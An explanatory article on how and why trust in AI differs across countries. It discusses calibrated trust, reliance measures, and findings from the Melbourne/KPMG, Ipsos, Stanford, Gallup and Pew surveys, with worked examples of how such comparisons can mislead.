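# Cross-cultural differences in calibrated trust toward autonomous AI systems

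## What calibrated trust is and how countries could be compared

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that drive cars, read medical images and answer questions. People in some countries report far more trust in AI than people in others. This may be because the systems work better in the high-trust countries, or because countries differ in culture, in confidence in the institutions that run and regulate the technology, or in how much people have used AI and what they hope to gain from it. The cause matters because if people in a low-trust country have correctly judged that the systems on offer to them are poor, a campaign to raise their trust would leave them worse off.

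### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Most later work uses this definition. Trust requires both conditions, because someone who knows exactly what a machine will do doesn't need to trust it, and neither does someone who loses nothing when it fails.

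Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the machine's advice, switching it on or handing it the task. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from the attitude of trust because other factors can also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems to save time, cut their workload or find out what the system can do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may even have to rely on a system they distrust. So heavy use of AI in a country is weak evidence that its people trust AI, and we can't safely assume that people who say they trust AI would follow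 its advice.

A system's reliability is how often it performs correctly in the conditions in which people use it. A car may hold its lane on a wide motorway curve but fail elsewhere. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust in automated vehicles* that a driver's trust may be well calibrated for one situation and badly calibrated for another. By the same reasoning, a product can be more reliable in one country than in another.

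### Matching trust to the system

Lee and See plot calibration on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Above the diagonal, trust exceeds capability, and people leave the machine to work when they should step in. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did this when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Below the diagonal, people reject a machine that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

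In a single decision, overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several examples of overreliance, including a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole and lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Underreliance, which psychologists call "algorithm aversion", can result from a machine's past errors, overconfidence in one's own ability or discomfort with automation.

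One mechanism behind overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person misses a critical event because the machine did not flag it. An experiment that only counts how often people follow bad advice will miss errors of omission.

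A match between trust and capability can also be luck. Someone who rates their trust in every machine at 80 out of 100 will match a system that is right 80% of the time, but their rating will stay at 80 after an update halves the system's accuracy. For this reason, Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, treat trust as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The usual test is to make the system better or worse and see whether people's reliance changes. Lee and See call this responsiveness "resolution"; a plainer name is sensitivity to reliability. In several studies they review, some participants' trust changed substantially with the machine's capability, while others' changed rather little.

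### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers according to its source, and many studies of automated driving have used their scheme.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Walker and colleagues describe it as a stable trait that exists before any contact with the system and varies with age, gender, personality and culture. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* likewise identifies upbringing, personality and cultural background as sources of a person's propensity to trust. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of a particular moment, such as the weather, the manoeuvre and how confident the driver feels. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into the trust people have before they use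 the system and the trust they form while using it. Manuals, news reports and friends influence the first part.

Surveys of baseline trust, the trust people have in a particular system before they have any experience with it, reflect both their disposition to trust and what they have read and heard. Two countries could therefore have different baselines because their news coverage differs, even if their people are equally disposed to trust.

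Walker and colleagues object that Hoff and Bashir did not clearly separate situational trust from learned trust, since people learn about a system by encountering it in successive situations. They prefer to distinguish the expectations people bring to a system from the calibration that happens during use. This distinction is more useful for comparing countries because a researcher can measure expectations before the first trial and then track how they change with experience.

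Lee and See thought that a person's disposition to trust matters most while a situation is ambiguous and matters less as the person gets to know the system. Walker and colleagues recount a road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. But drivers also tended to forget limits of the system that they had read about but never encountered on the road, so their trust was not necessarily accurate even once it was steady. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the United Kingdom judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. General propensity to trust AI, measured beforehand, still predicted trust in the system at the end, and the researchers found no sign that calibration improved along the way. Participants didn't know the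 correct diagnoses, though, so they had little to learn from, much like people who ask a chatbot a question whose answer they cannot check.

### Four explanations of national differences

The simplest explanation for a gap in trust between two countries is that their AI systems differ. If so, trust should be higher where the systems work better, and it should fall in either country when its system gets worse. The gap should close when people in both countries use the same system under the same conditions. A difference in systems is the only explanation under which the gap is a sign of good calibration.

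If a gap in trust between countries reflects a cultural disposition, it should appear before people have used the system, persist when the system is identical, and recur across different kinds of automation. It should also remain when the people compared have similar incomes, schooling and experience. Lee and See cite a questionnaire answered by 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans, in which the Americans were more trusting of other people in general, and a study of online shopping in which Finns were the most wary of a complex website and Icelanders the most trusting. They also cite a finding that differences in social trust between countries account for over 64% of the variance in internet adoption, although national income could drive both.

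Culture is harder to isolate than these results suggest. Lee and See define it as norms and expectations that reflect shared educational and life experiences, so an occupation can have a culture too. In the explanation they report for the Japanese answers, stable, mutually committed relationships make dealings less uncertain and so reduce the need for trust. This explanation has more to do with how a society organises its dealings than with national temperament.

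A third explanation is trust in institutions. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. If AI works the same way, people who trust their government, regulators or technology companies should trust AI more than compatriots who don't, and the gap between countries should shrink once researchers adjust for institutional trust. A scandal or a new law should also change how much people trust AI, even if the software stays the same. This can be rational, because where a strict regulator does keep bad systems off the market, confidence in the regulator is a fair guide to reliability.

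Experience and economic hope are often grouped together as a fourth explanation, but they predict different patterns in the data. If experience explains trust, users should trust AI more than non-users in the same country, and the gap between countries should narrow among people who use it equally often. Lee and See report a similar result from aviation, where pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. If hope explains trust, people who expect AI to bring jobs, income or services should trust it more, even if they have never used it, and their trust should fade if those gains don't arrive. Knowledge and hope can also have opposite effects. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, report that AI literacy tends to lower trust in a system whose workings users cannot see, while a stronger sense of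 its practical value tends to raise reliance.

All four explanations may be partly true. Countries with different incomes also tend to differ in their institutions and exposure to AI, so a correlation across a few dozen countries will rarely be enough to separate the explanations. An experiment that gives everyone the same system can at least rule out the first.

### A baseline and a sensitivity

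A simple model makes the problem with average trust visible. Put trust and reliability on the same scale from 0 to 100 and write

trust = baseline + sensitivity × reliability.

Perfect calibration at every level of reliability would mean a baseline of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Suppose country A has a baseline of 20 and a sensitivity of 0.5, and its people use systems that are right 80% of the time. Their trust is 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60. If a survey in country B finds trust of 40, B could differ from A in just one of three ways. Its baseline could be 0, its sensitivity could be 0.25, or its systems could be right only 40% of the time. In the third case, B's trust would equal its systems' reliability, while A's would be 20 points too low.

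One survey gives one number per country, but the model has three unknowns. To estimate them separately, researchers have to measure trust in each country at two or more known levels of reliability. The slope between the measurements gives the sensitivity, and extending the line to zero reliability gives the baseline. Researchers also need answers to mean the same thing in both countries, a property called measurement invariance. The straight line is a simplification because people give undue weight to striking experiences, so a single crash may change trust more than the failure rate justifies.

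A high baseline of trust does not imply low sensitivity. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this still needs investigation. We therefore cannot tell from a country's high average trust whether its users are gullible or attentive.

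### How the better judge can get the worse score

The same problem arises with behaviour. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. People in country A follow 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while people in country B follow 70% and 10%. In both countries, people who reject a right answer always end up with a wrong one, and people who reject a wrong answer end up with a right one half the time.

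| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 8 | 18 |
| Correct after rejecting a wrong answer | 4 | 9 |
| Total correct | 76 | 65 |

People in B judge advice much better than people in A. They follow right answers 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 30 in A. But A still gets 11 more questions right, because the AI is usually right and B rejects 24 of its correct answers along with most of its wrong ones. Always following the AI would have produced 80 correct answers, more than either country got.

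Overall agreement with the AI is just as misleading. People in country A accept more than half of the AI's mistakes, but they could seem well calibrated by this measure because they follow the AI on 84 of 100 questions, close to the 80 it gets right. People in country B follow it on 58.

The ranking depends on the AI's accuracy and on how serious each kind of error is. If A and B each keep their rates of following the AI but its accuracy drops to 50%, A gets 55 right and B gets 57.5. They tie at an accuracy of about 56%. At the original accuracy, B also does better if an error made by following the AI is more than 2.1 times as serious as any other error, because A makes 12 such errors and B makes 2. A final score therefore reflects both people's judgement and the quality of the system they used.

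### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers nonetheless use final accuracy more than any other measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means relying on advice when it is right and not when it is wrong, and found that 16 measured accuracy. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither of these last two measures accounts for whether the advice was right.

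Two error rates allow a better comparison. In its simplest form, the overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people follow, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject. Country A has an overreliance rate of 60% and an underreliance rate of 10%, while country B's rates are 10% and 30%. A comparison needs both rates, because a population that rejected every answer would have an overreliance rate of zero. Of the 22 studies, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance, so the evidence is weighted towards the dangers of trusting too much.

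Agreement may still have nothing to do with the AI, because the person may have known the answer already. Most experiments therefore run in two steps: people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already agrees with the advice, so only the disagreements count. They yield a pair of measures:

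- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person stands firm.

If someone's first answer is wrong on 40 questions that the AI gets right, and they switch to the AI's answer on 30 of them, their relative AI reliance is 0.75. If the same person's first answer is right on 10 questions that the AI gets wrong, and they keep it on 4, their relative self-reliance is 0.4. This person readily accepts good advice but also easily gives up correct answers, and a single score would not show both tendencies.

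Questionnaires cannot replace such measures. Participants in the skin-lesion study rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and correlations among the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people may not reliably distinguish these concepts, and their participants all answered in the same language.

The behavioural measures also have a limit, because they require somebody to know the right answer. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches and asks an AI which way to go. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. Every measure above would record correct reliance on correct advice, though the hiker cared about more than the length of the path. Researchers could use decision theory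 to write the hiker's goals into the benchmark, but Benk and Sokol argue that this works only once the goals, options and possible outcomes are settled, and settling them is often the hard part. Researchers can compare how well people in two countries calibrate their trust where a question has an agreed answer. Where people want different things from a system, as they do with personal advice, researchers can compare how much people in each country trust it but have no standard for judging either group mistaken.

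## The 47-country survey of trust in AI

The University of Melbourne led one of the largest comparisons of national trust in AI, partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. Trust was much higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. The researchers also asked about experience, hopes, fears and confidence in institutions, so their data bear on several explanations for national differences. They did not measure how well any AI system worked.

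### How the survey measured trust

Everyone read a short definition of AI. Gillespie and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to answer questions about AI in general, AI that generates text and images, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, or AI that helps managers decide whom to hire and promote.

The trust scale consisted of seven questions about how willing people were to rely on the system's output, to share personal information with it so that it could do a task for them, and simply to trust it. Because the questions were about willingness rather than behavior, the scale measures trust, not reliance. Answers ran from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing), and a country's headline figure is the share of people who were at least "somewhat willing".

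Nine other questions covered whether people thought AI systems were accurate, helpful, safe and ethically sound. Across all countries, 58% saw AI as trustworthy in this sense, but only 46% were willing to trust it. The researchers attribute this gap to the risk of harm, which people take on when they trust a system but not when they only call it trustworthy. People also thought better of AI's technical ability (65% positive) than of its safety and ethics (52%). People with low trust scores may therefore think a system's answers are accurate and still not want to give it their medical records.

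### Which countries trust AI most

In the 17 emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in the 30 advanced economies. The share who at least moderately accepted its use was 84% in the emerging economies and 65% in the advanced ones. Trust was highest in Nigeria (79%), India (76%), Egypt (71%), China (68%) and the United Arab Emirates (65%). It was lowest in Finland (25%), Japan (28%), the Czech Republic (31%), Germany (32%) and France (33%). It was 41% in the United States and 42% in the United Kingdom.

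Percentages like these make countries look further apart than their average scores do. Nigeria and Finland differ by 54 percentage points, but their average scores on the seven-point scale are 5.3 and 3.2, about a third of the scale apart. The typical Nigerian is somewhat willing to trust AI, and the typical Finn is mildly unwilling.

The two groups of countries also overlap. Norway, an advanced economy, is at 54%, well above Poland, an emerging one, at 41%. The "emerging" group follows the International Monetary Fund's classification and includes wealthy Gulf states. Online panels in emerging economies tend to reach people who are more educated and urban than the general population, though the differences between countries held when the researchers controlled for age and education.

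The survey offers only indirect evidence on whether AI systems work better where trust is high, and most of it suggests they do not. Employees in emerging and advanced economies were equally likely to use publicly available AI tools at work (71% and 70%), so many of them were probably using similar products, though these may perform differently across languages. Among people with experience of the kind of AI they were asked about, those in emerging economies were slightly more likely to have experienced harms such as inaccurate results or lost privacy (46%, against 40% in advanced economies), but much more likely to have seen benefits (82% against 65%).

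One reason for this, Gillespie says in Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, is that AI brings greater relative benefits to people in emerging economies. A medical chatbot that is right 80% of the time is a poor substitute for a good doctor but may be much better than no doctor. Two people could agree on how reliable the chatbot is, and the one without a doctor could sensibly be more willing to rely on it. Because the trust scale measures willingness, it would record this as a difference in trust.

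### What predicts trust

To compare possible influences on trust, Gillespie and colleagues grouped them into four predictors and fitted a structural equation model to the pooled answers from all countries. This type of model is a set of linked regressions that also allows for error in the questionnaire measures. The table gives each predictor's weight and an example of how the two groups of countries differ on it.

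| Predictor | Weight | Example | Emerging | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in institutions and safeguards | 0.62 | Think current safeguards are adequate | 55% | 37% |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | Expect AI to bring benefits | 90% | 79% |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | Have had AI training or education | 50% | 32% |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | Worry about negative outcomes | 78% | 79% |

A weight of 0.62 means that, among people with the same scores on the other three predictors, trust is 0.62 standard deviations higher for those whose institutional confidence is one standard deviation higher. Together, the four predictors account for 79% of the variation in trust.

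Fear of AI explains very little of the gap between the two groups of countries, because its weight is small and people in both groups are about equally worried. Hope is a more likely explanation, since people in emerging economies expect more from AI and hope has nearly three times the weight of fear. Institutional confidence appears to matter most. It combines the belief that laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence that governments, companies, universities and hospitals will use AI in the public interest. The groups differ especially sharply in their confidence in large technology companies, with 84% of people in emerging economies having at least moderate confidence in them, compared with 64% in advanced economies.

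However, the weight of 0.62 probably overstates how much institutions matter. One question about safeguards asked whether there were enough "to make me feel comfortable with the use of AI", and another asked whether the law helps make AI use safe. The trust side of the model also includes beliefs about whether AI is safe. Someone who feels comfortable with AI is likely to agree with all of these statements, so part of the relationship may come from asking about the same feeling twice. Also, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so most people who judged the safeguards adequate or inadequate can't have been assessing particular rules.

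The direction of influence is also uncertain. Confidence in a regulator may lead people to trust AI, but people who like AI may assume that someone is keeping it safe. Gillespie and colleagues say that their data, which come from one questionnaire at one time, cannot establish causes. A model of pooled individuals also does not show how much of the gap between, say, Nigeria and Finland would remain if people in both had the same confidence in institutions.

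Other work on national attitudes points to a similar mixture of influences. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), a summary of the polling company's survey of 30 countries, links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* attributes Japanese attitudes to a bleak economic outlook, low trust in authorities, and low adoption combined with concerns about use. These accounts fit the Melbourne results, but Japan scores low on hope, institutional trust and experience at once, which makes it hard to isolate one cause.

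### Unchecked use and mistakes at work

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. Both figures include people who said this happened "rarely". Counting only those who said it happened at least sometimes, the figures were 42% and 31%.

National figures come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI Nigeria snapshot* (2025) and its companion snapshots for India, China, New Zealand and Australia (all 2025). For the United States, KPMG's *Trust in AI 2025* (2025) gives the rate of unchecked reliance, and *Invisible risks*, from the CHRO Association, a body for human-resources executives, gives the rate of mistakes. In the table, the trust column covers the general public and the other columns cover employees.

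| Country | Willing to trust AI | Relied on AI output without evaluating it | Made mistakes due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 72% | 61% |
| India | 76% | 81% | 73% |
| China | 68% | 78% | 73% |
| United States | 41% | 58% | 57% |
| Australia | 36% | 57% | 59% |
| New Zealand | 34% | 51% | 46% |

Unchecked reliance is more common in all three high-trust countries than in any of the low-trust ones. The pattern is weaker for mistakes. Nigeria has the highest trust in the survey, but its rate of mistakes is only two points above Australia's. Nigerians also report less unchecked reliance than Indians or Chinese, despite trusting AI more.

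People in high-trust countries use AI more often, which can make them look less careful than they are. In emerging economies, 24% of employees use it daily, compared with 12% in advanced economies. Suppose two employees each fail to check AI output 5% of the time. An employee who has used AI ten times has a 40% chance of having skipped at least one check, while one who has used it fifty times has a 92% chance. Asking whether they have ever skipped a check will make the second employee look more careless, though both have the same habits. Ranking countries by carefulness would require adjusting the "ever" figures for frequency of use.

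The rate of mistakes has a similar problem because it depends on how often people use AI, how often the AI is wrong, how often they catch its errors and how willing they are to admit the ones they missed. In Australia, more people reported making mistakes than reported relying on AI output without checking it. Some people who said they always evaluated the output must therefore still have made mistakes, perhaps by misreading a correct answer.

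### Why national patterns may not hold for individuals

Even if countries with more trust in AI do have more unchecked use, people who trust AI aren't necessarily more likely to skip the checks. For example, two imaginary countries might have 100 AI users each. In the first, 80 people trust AI, and 60 of them have used its output unchecked, as have 18 of the 20 who don't trust it, for a total of 78. In the second, 30 people trust AI, and 12 of them have used its output unchecked, as have 42 of the 70 who don't trust it, for a total of 54. The first country has more trust and more unchecked use, but in both countries the people who trust AI are less likely than the others to have used its output unchecked.

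The more trusting country has more unchecked use. But within each country, the people who trust AI are less likely to have used it unchecked (75% against 90% in the more trusting country, and 40% against 60% in the other). This could happen if employers in the more trusting country set tighter deadlines, so that everyone there checks less. Concluding from the country averages that people who trust AI are more likely to use it unchecked would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group averages.

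People in richer countries tend to trust AI less, but across the survey's whole sample, people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust it as people with low incomes. Someone who saw only the national averages would probably have guessed that people with higher incomes trust AI less.

Gillespie and colleagues asked individual employees how often they verify AI output, consider a tool's limitations and think about whether they are using it appropriately, and combined the answers into a measure of critical engagement. Trust in AI at work predicted less critical engagement (with a weight of −0.24), while AI literacy (0.41) and having seen performance benefits from AI (0.21) predicted more. The researchers warn employers against encouraging "blind, uncritical trust".

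That weight of −0.24 compares employees who have the same literacy and have seen the same benefits. In practice, trusting employees tend to have more of both. In a linear model, we can estimate the overall correlation by adding to the direct weight each other predictor's weight multiplied by its correlation with trust. Trust at work correlates with measures of literacy at between 0.23 and 0.45, and with benefits at 0.53. At the upper end this gives

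−0.24 + 0.41 × 0.45 + 0.21 × 0.53 ≈ 0.06,

and at the lower end about −0.03. This is a rough calculation that leaves out two weaker predictors, but it suggests that trusting employees as a group engage with AI about as critically as their colleagues do. Higher trust may make a given person less careful, but an employer couldn't use trust to pick out the careless staff.

Employees with AI training were more likely to engage critically most of the time (53%, against 40% of those without it), but they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The second difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. People may check carefully on important tasks and skip checking on trivial ones, or training may make them more aware of their lapses, so reports of unchecked use do not necessarily show poor judgement about when to check.

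### Whether the pattern has lasted

Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI in those countries had fallen from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using it at work had risen from 54% to 67%. Willingness fell most in Japan (from 43% to 21%) and Brazil (from 67% to 53%). India and China had the highest average scores in both years.

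The researchers think people became more realistic about AI as they met its errors. If so, the fall in trust would suggest that people respond to how reliable AI is. But AI systems also improved greatly over those two years, which might have led people who were tracking reliability to trust them more. The comparison can't show whether people were responding to reliability, because it surveyed different people in each year and covered only AI in general, AI in healthcare and AI in human resources. It left out generative AI, with which people had gained the most new experience. People who use AI more do trust it more (a correlation of 0.48), but trust fell while use was spreading, which counts against the simple explanation that using AI makes people trust it more.

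More recent polls show the same geographic pattern. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half were nervous about them. In North American and European countries, excitement was generally low and nervousness high. Across all 30 countries, 59% of people said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said they made them nervous, up two percentage points.

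Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country survey published in June 2026, again found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI on average and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and people often felt both. Ipsos reports that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys.

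The polls are more consistent on which regions are positive about AI than on how opinion is changing. Ipsos found that between 2022 and 2025 the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. On Gillespie and colleagues' similar question, the average score fell in both countries between 2022 and 2024. They asked how benefits compare with risks "for you personally", whereas Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI. The surveys also ended at different times. A change of a few points in one country may therefore reflect the choice of question as much as a change in attitudes.

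Excitement and nervousness also differ from trust, since a person can be excited by a system they would never rely on. The Ipsos results support the claim that regional differences in feelings about AI persist, but they do not replicate the Melbourne trust scores.

### Workplace use and national adoption

The AI Index also includes the Melbourne figures on work. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used AI at least every few months, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. In the same publication, Stanford HAI presents data on whole populations, in which AI adoption rises with income per head.

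The two findings are compatible because they describe different people. The workplace figures cover employed people who answer online surveys, and Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. If such people made up a fifth of a country's adults, and 90% of them used AI while nobody else did, a survey of that group would find 90% use, but only 18% of all adults would be users. A wealthy country where half of all adults use AI would look far behind in a comparison of the surveyed groups and far ahead in a comparison of whole populations.

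This also affects how we should read the trust figures. Nigeria's 79% may accurately describe trust among professionals who already use AI there. It is a much poorer guide to the views of a farmer or market trader who has never tried AI, and whose trust may depend on what other people have told them.

### Trusting advice and handing over decisions

Most of the survey concerns AI that provides information or recommendations. Letting an AI agent make a purchase or send a message in someone's name requires a different kind of trust, because the person may not see a mistake until it has had consequences. The only related question on the trust scale is whether people would share information so that an AI system could perform a task for them.

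Gillespie and colleagues came closest to measuring delegation when they asked employees which division of control between humans and AI was most acceptable for managers' decisions on hiring, promotion, pay and the allocation of work. The most popular choice, at 45%, was 75% human and 25% AI, followed by an even split (29%) and full human control (14%). Ten percent wanted AI to have 75% of the control, and only 2% wanted it to have full control, although about half of the employees surveyed said they trusted AI at work. These figures are worldwide and concern decisions made about employees rather than tasks that people hand over for their own benefit. Even so, the gap between trusting AI and wanting it to decide alone makes national scores for trust in AI's output a poor guide to how many people in a country would let an agent act alone.

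### What the survey can say about calibration

The survey did not measure how reliable the AI systems were, so it cannot show whether Nigerians and Finns differ in baseline trust, in sensitivity to reliability or in the quality of the systems they use. Describing the same system to everyone helps a little, but a description of healthcare AI may make people think of a well-equipped hospital in one country and a phone app in another.

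People who report a mistake caused by accepting false AI output have relied on it too much, so the high rates of such reports suggest that overreliance is common in both trusting and wary countries. The survey did not measure how often people rejected correct output. New Zealanders' lower rate of mistakes could therefore reflect good judgement, or it could result from rejecting a great deal of useful help.

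This difficulty also affects the researchers' interpretation. They describe low trust in advanced economies as "appropriate rational caution" and say that high trust in emerging economies does not rest on "blind optimism", because people there report more benefits than people elsewhere and just as many harms. Both descriptions could be right if the benefits and alternatives differ enough between countries. But one group may trust AI too much, the other may trust it too little, or both. Survey researchers could begin to find out by showing people in every country the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and asking which they would use.

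## Gallup's global questions and whether answers can be compared

A difference between two countries' survey answers reflects a difference in attitudes only if people in both understood the question and used the answer options in the same way. The polling company Gallup looked into this before it added questions on AI to its 2026 World Poll, which will cover more than 140 countries in partnership with Microsoft. In September 2026 it published results from the first 37 countries, with a headline about optimism. A separate 37-country report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, came out within a week of Gallup's and had a headline about job losses.

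### How Gallup wrote its questions

Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 interviews that Gallup held in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025. Local interviewers tested draft questions on AI users and non-users, exploring how they interpreted each question and arrived at an answer. Many misunderstandings would go unnoticed in a finished survey, because people who misread a question still answer it.

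Gallup first tried an abstract definition of AI as enabling computers to do things that usually require human thinking, but it confused people more than it helped them. The final version lists common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, and answering questions) and names specific AI tools, with different examples in different countries. These examples make the question easier to understand, but they mean that people in two countries may be judging different products.

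Asking people to choose whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future also failed, because many said both. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant worried about jobs for people early in their careers but not about his or her own job. Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes/no questions about whether AI made people feel emotions such as happiness, sadness and worry.

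Before they heard any definition, participants generally took AI to mean chatbots, and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use for prediction. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Gallup's final definition emphasizes text, images and answers, which keeps people thinking of chatbots. Gallup's results are therefore mostly about software that gives people answers and leaves the decisions to them. They are weak evidence about systems that act on their own, such as driverless cars, drones or AI agents that spend money.

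### What Gallup found

Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summarises the result as optimism outweighing concern, with high levels of worry in Western countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. Most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 countries, but to benefit their country in only 18.

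*Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the median country, 72% of people who had heard of AI had at least one positive feeling about it and 41% had at least one negative feeling. Negative feelings were more common than positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Worry was highest in the United States (74%), followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%) and the United Kingdom (63%).

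Trust was lower than these feelings might suggest. In the median country, only 36% strongly trusted AI to be accurate, and the figure passed 50% only in Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, says that the survey measured only trust in AI to provide accurate information, and that trust can also involve safety, fairness and privacy. Nigeria and China also rank near the top of the Melbourne survey, which asked about willingness to rely on AI, so their high position is unlikely to be specific to one question, although a national habit of giving favourable answers would affect both surveys.

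Gallup found that Americans who used AI more often were more likely to trust its accuracy strongly: 45% of daily users did, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of less frequent users and 8% of people who had never used it. Gallup can't tell whether use builds trust or trusting people use AI more. Either way, experience doesn't explain Western worry well. In the seven wealthy Western countries, 29% of people used AI daily, against 17% in the other 30 countries, and even among Americans who used it daily, 68% were worried. National wealth doesn't always bring worry either. Singapore had the survey's largest share of daily users, at 46%, and Begeek reports that more than 80% of Singaporeans who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

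### Why Gallup's headline was optimistic and Pew's was not

The headlines differ partly because they cover different topics. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) leads with a question about employment, and people can like a technology that they expect to destroy jobs. In South Korea, for example, 76% of people expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, the joint highest share in Pew's survey, according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН. Yet South Korea was also one of only five countries, with Ghana, Nigeria, Israel and Bangladesh, where more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned.

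But Pew also found more concern than excitement in most countries, so the jobs question is only part of the explanation. The wording of the question about feelings also matters. Gallup let people report as many feelings as they had, while Pew asked them to weigh concern against excitement, with "equally concerned and excited" as a middle option. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

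The same population could produce both sets of results. The most common feeling in Gallup's survey was curiosity, which Gallup appears to have counted as positive, but a person can be curious without being excited. The table shows how 100 hypothetical people whose answers to Gallup match its medians might answer Pew.

| Feelings reported to Gallup | People | More concerned | Equally | More excited | No answer |
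|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only positive | 45 | 0 | 29 | 16 | 0 |
| Both | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Only negative | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 42 | 16 | 8 |

Gallup would report that 72 of these people felt positive and 41 felt negative, while Pew would report that twice as many were concerned as excited.

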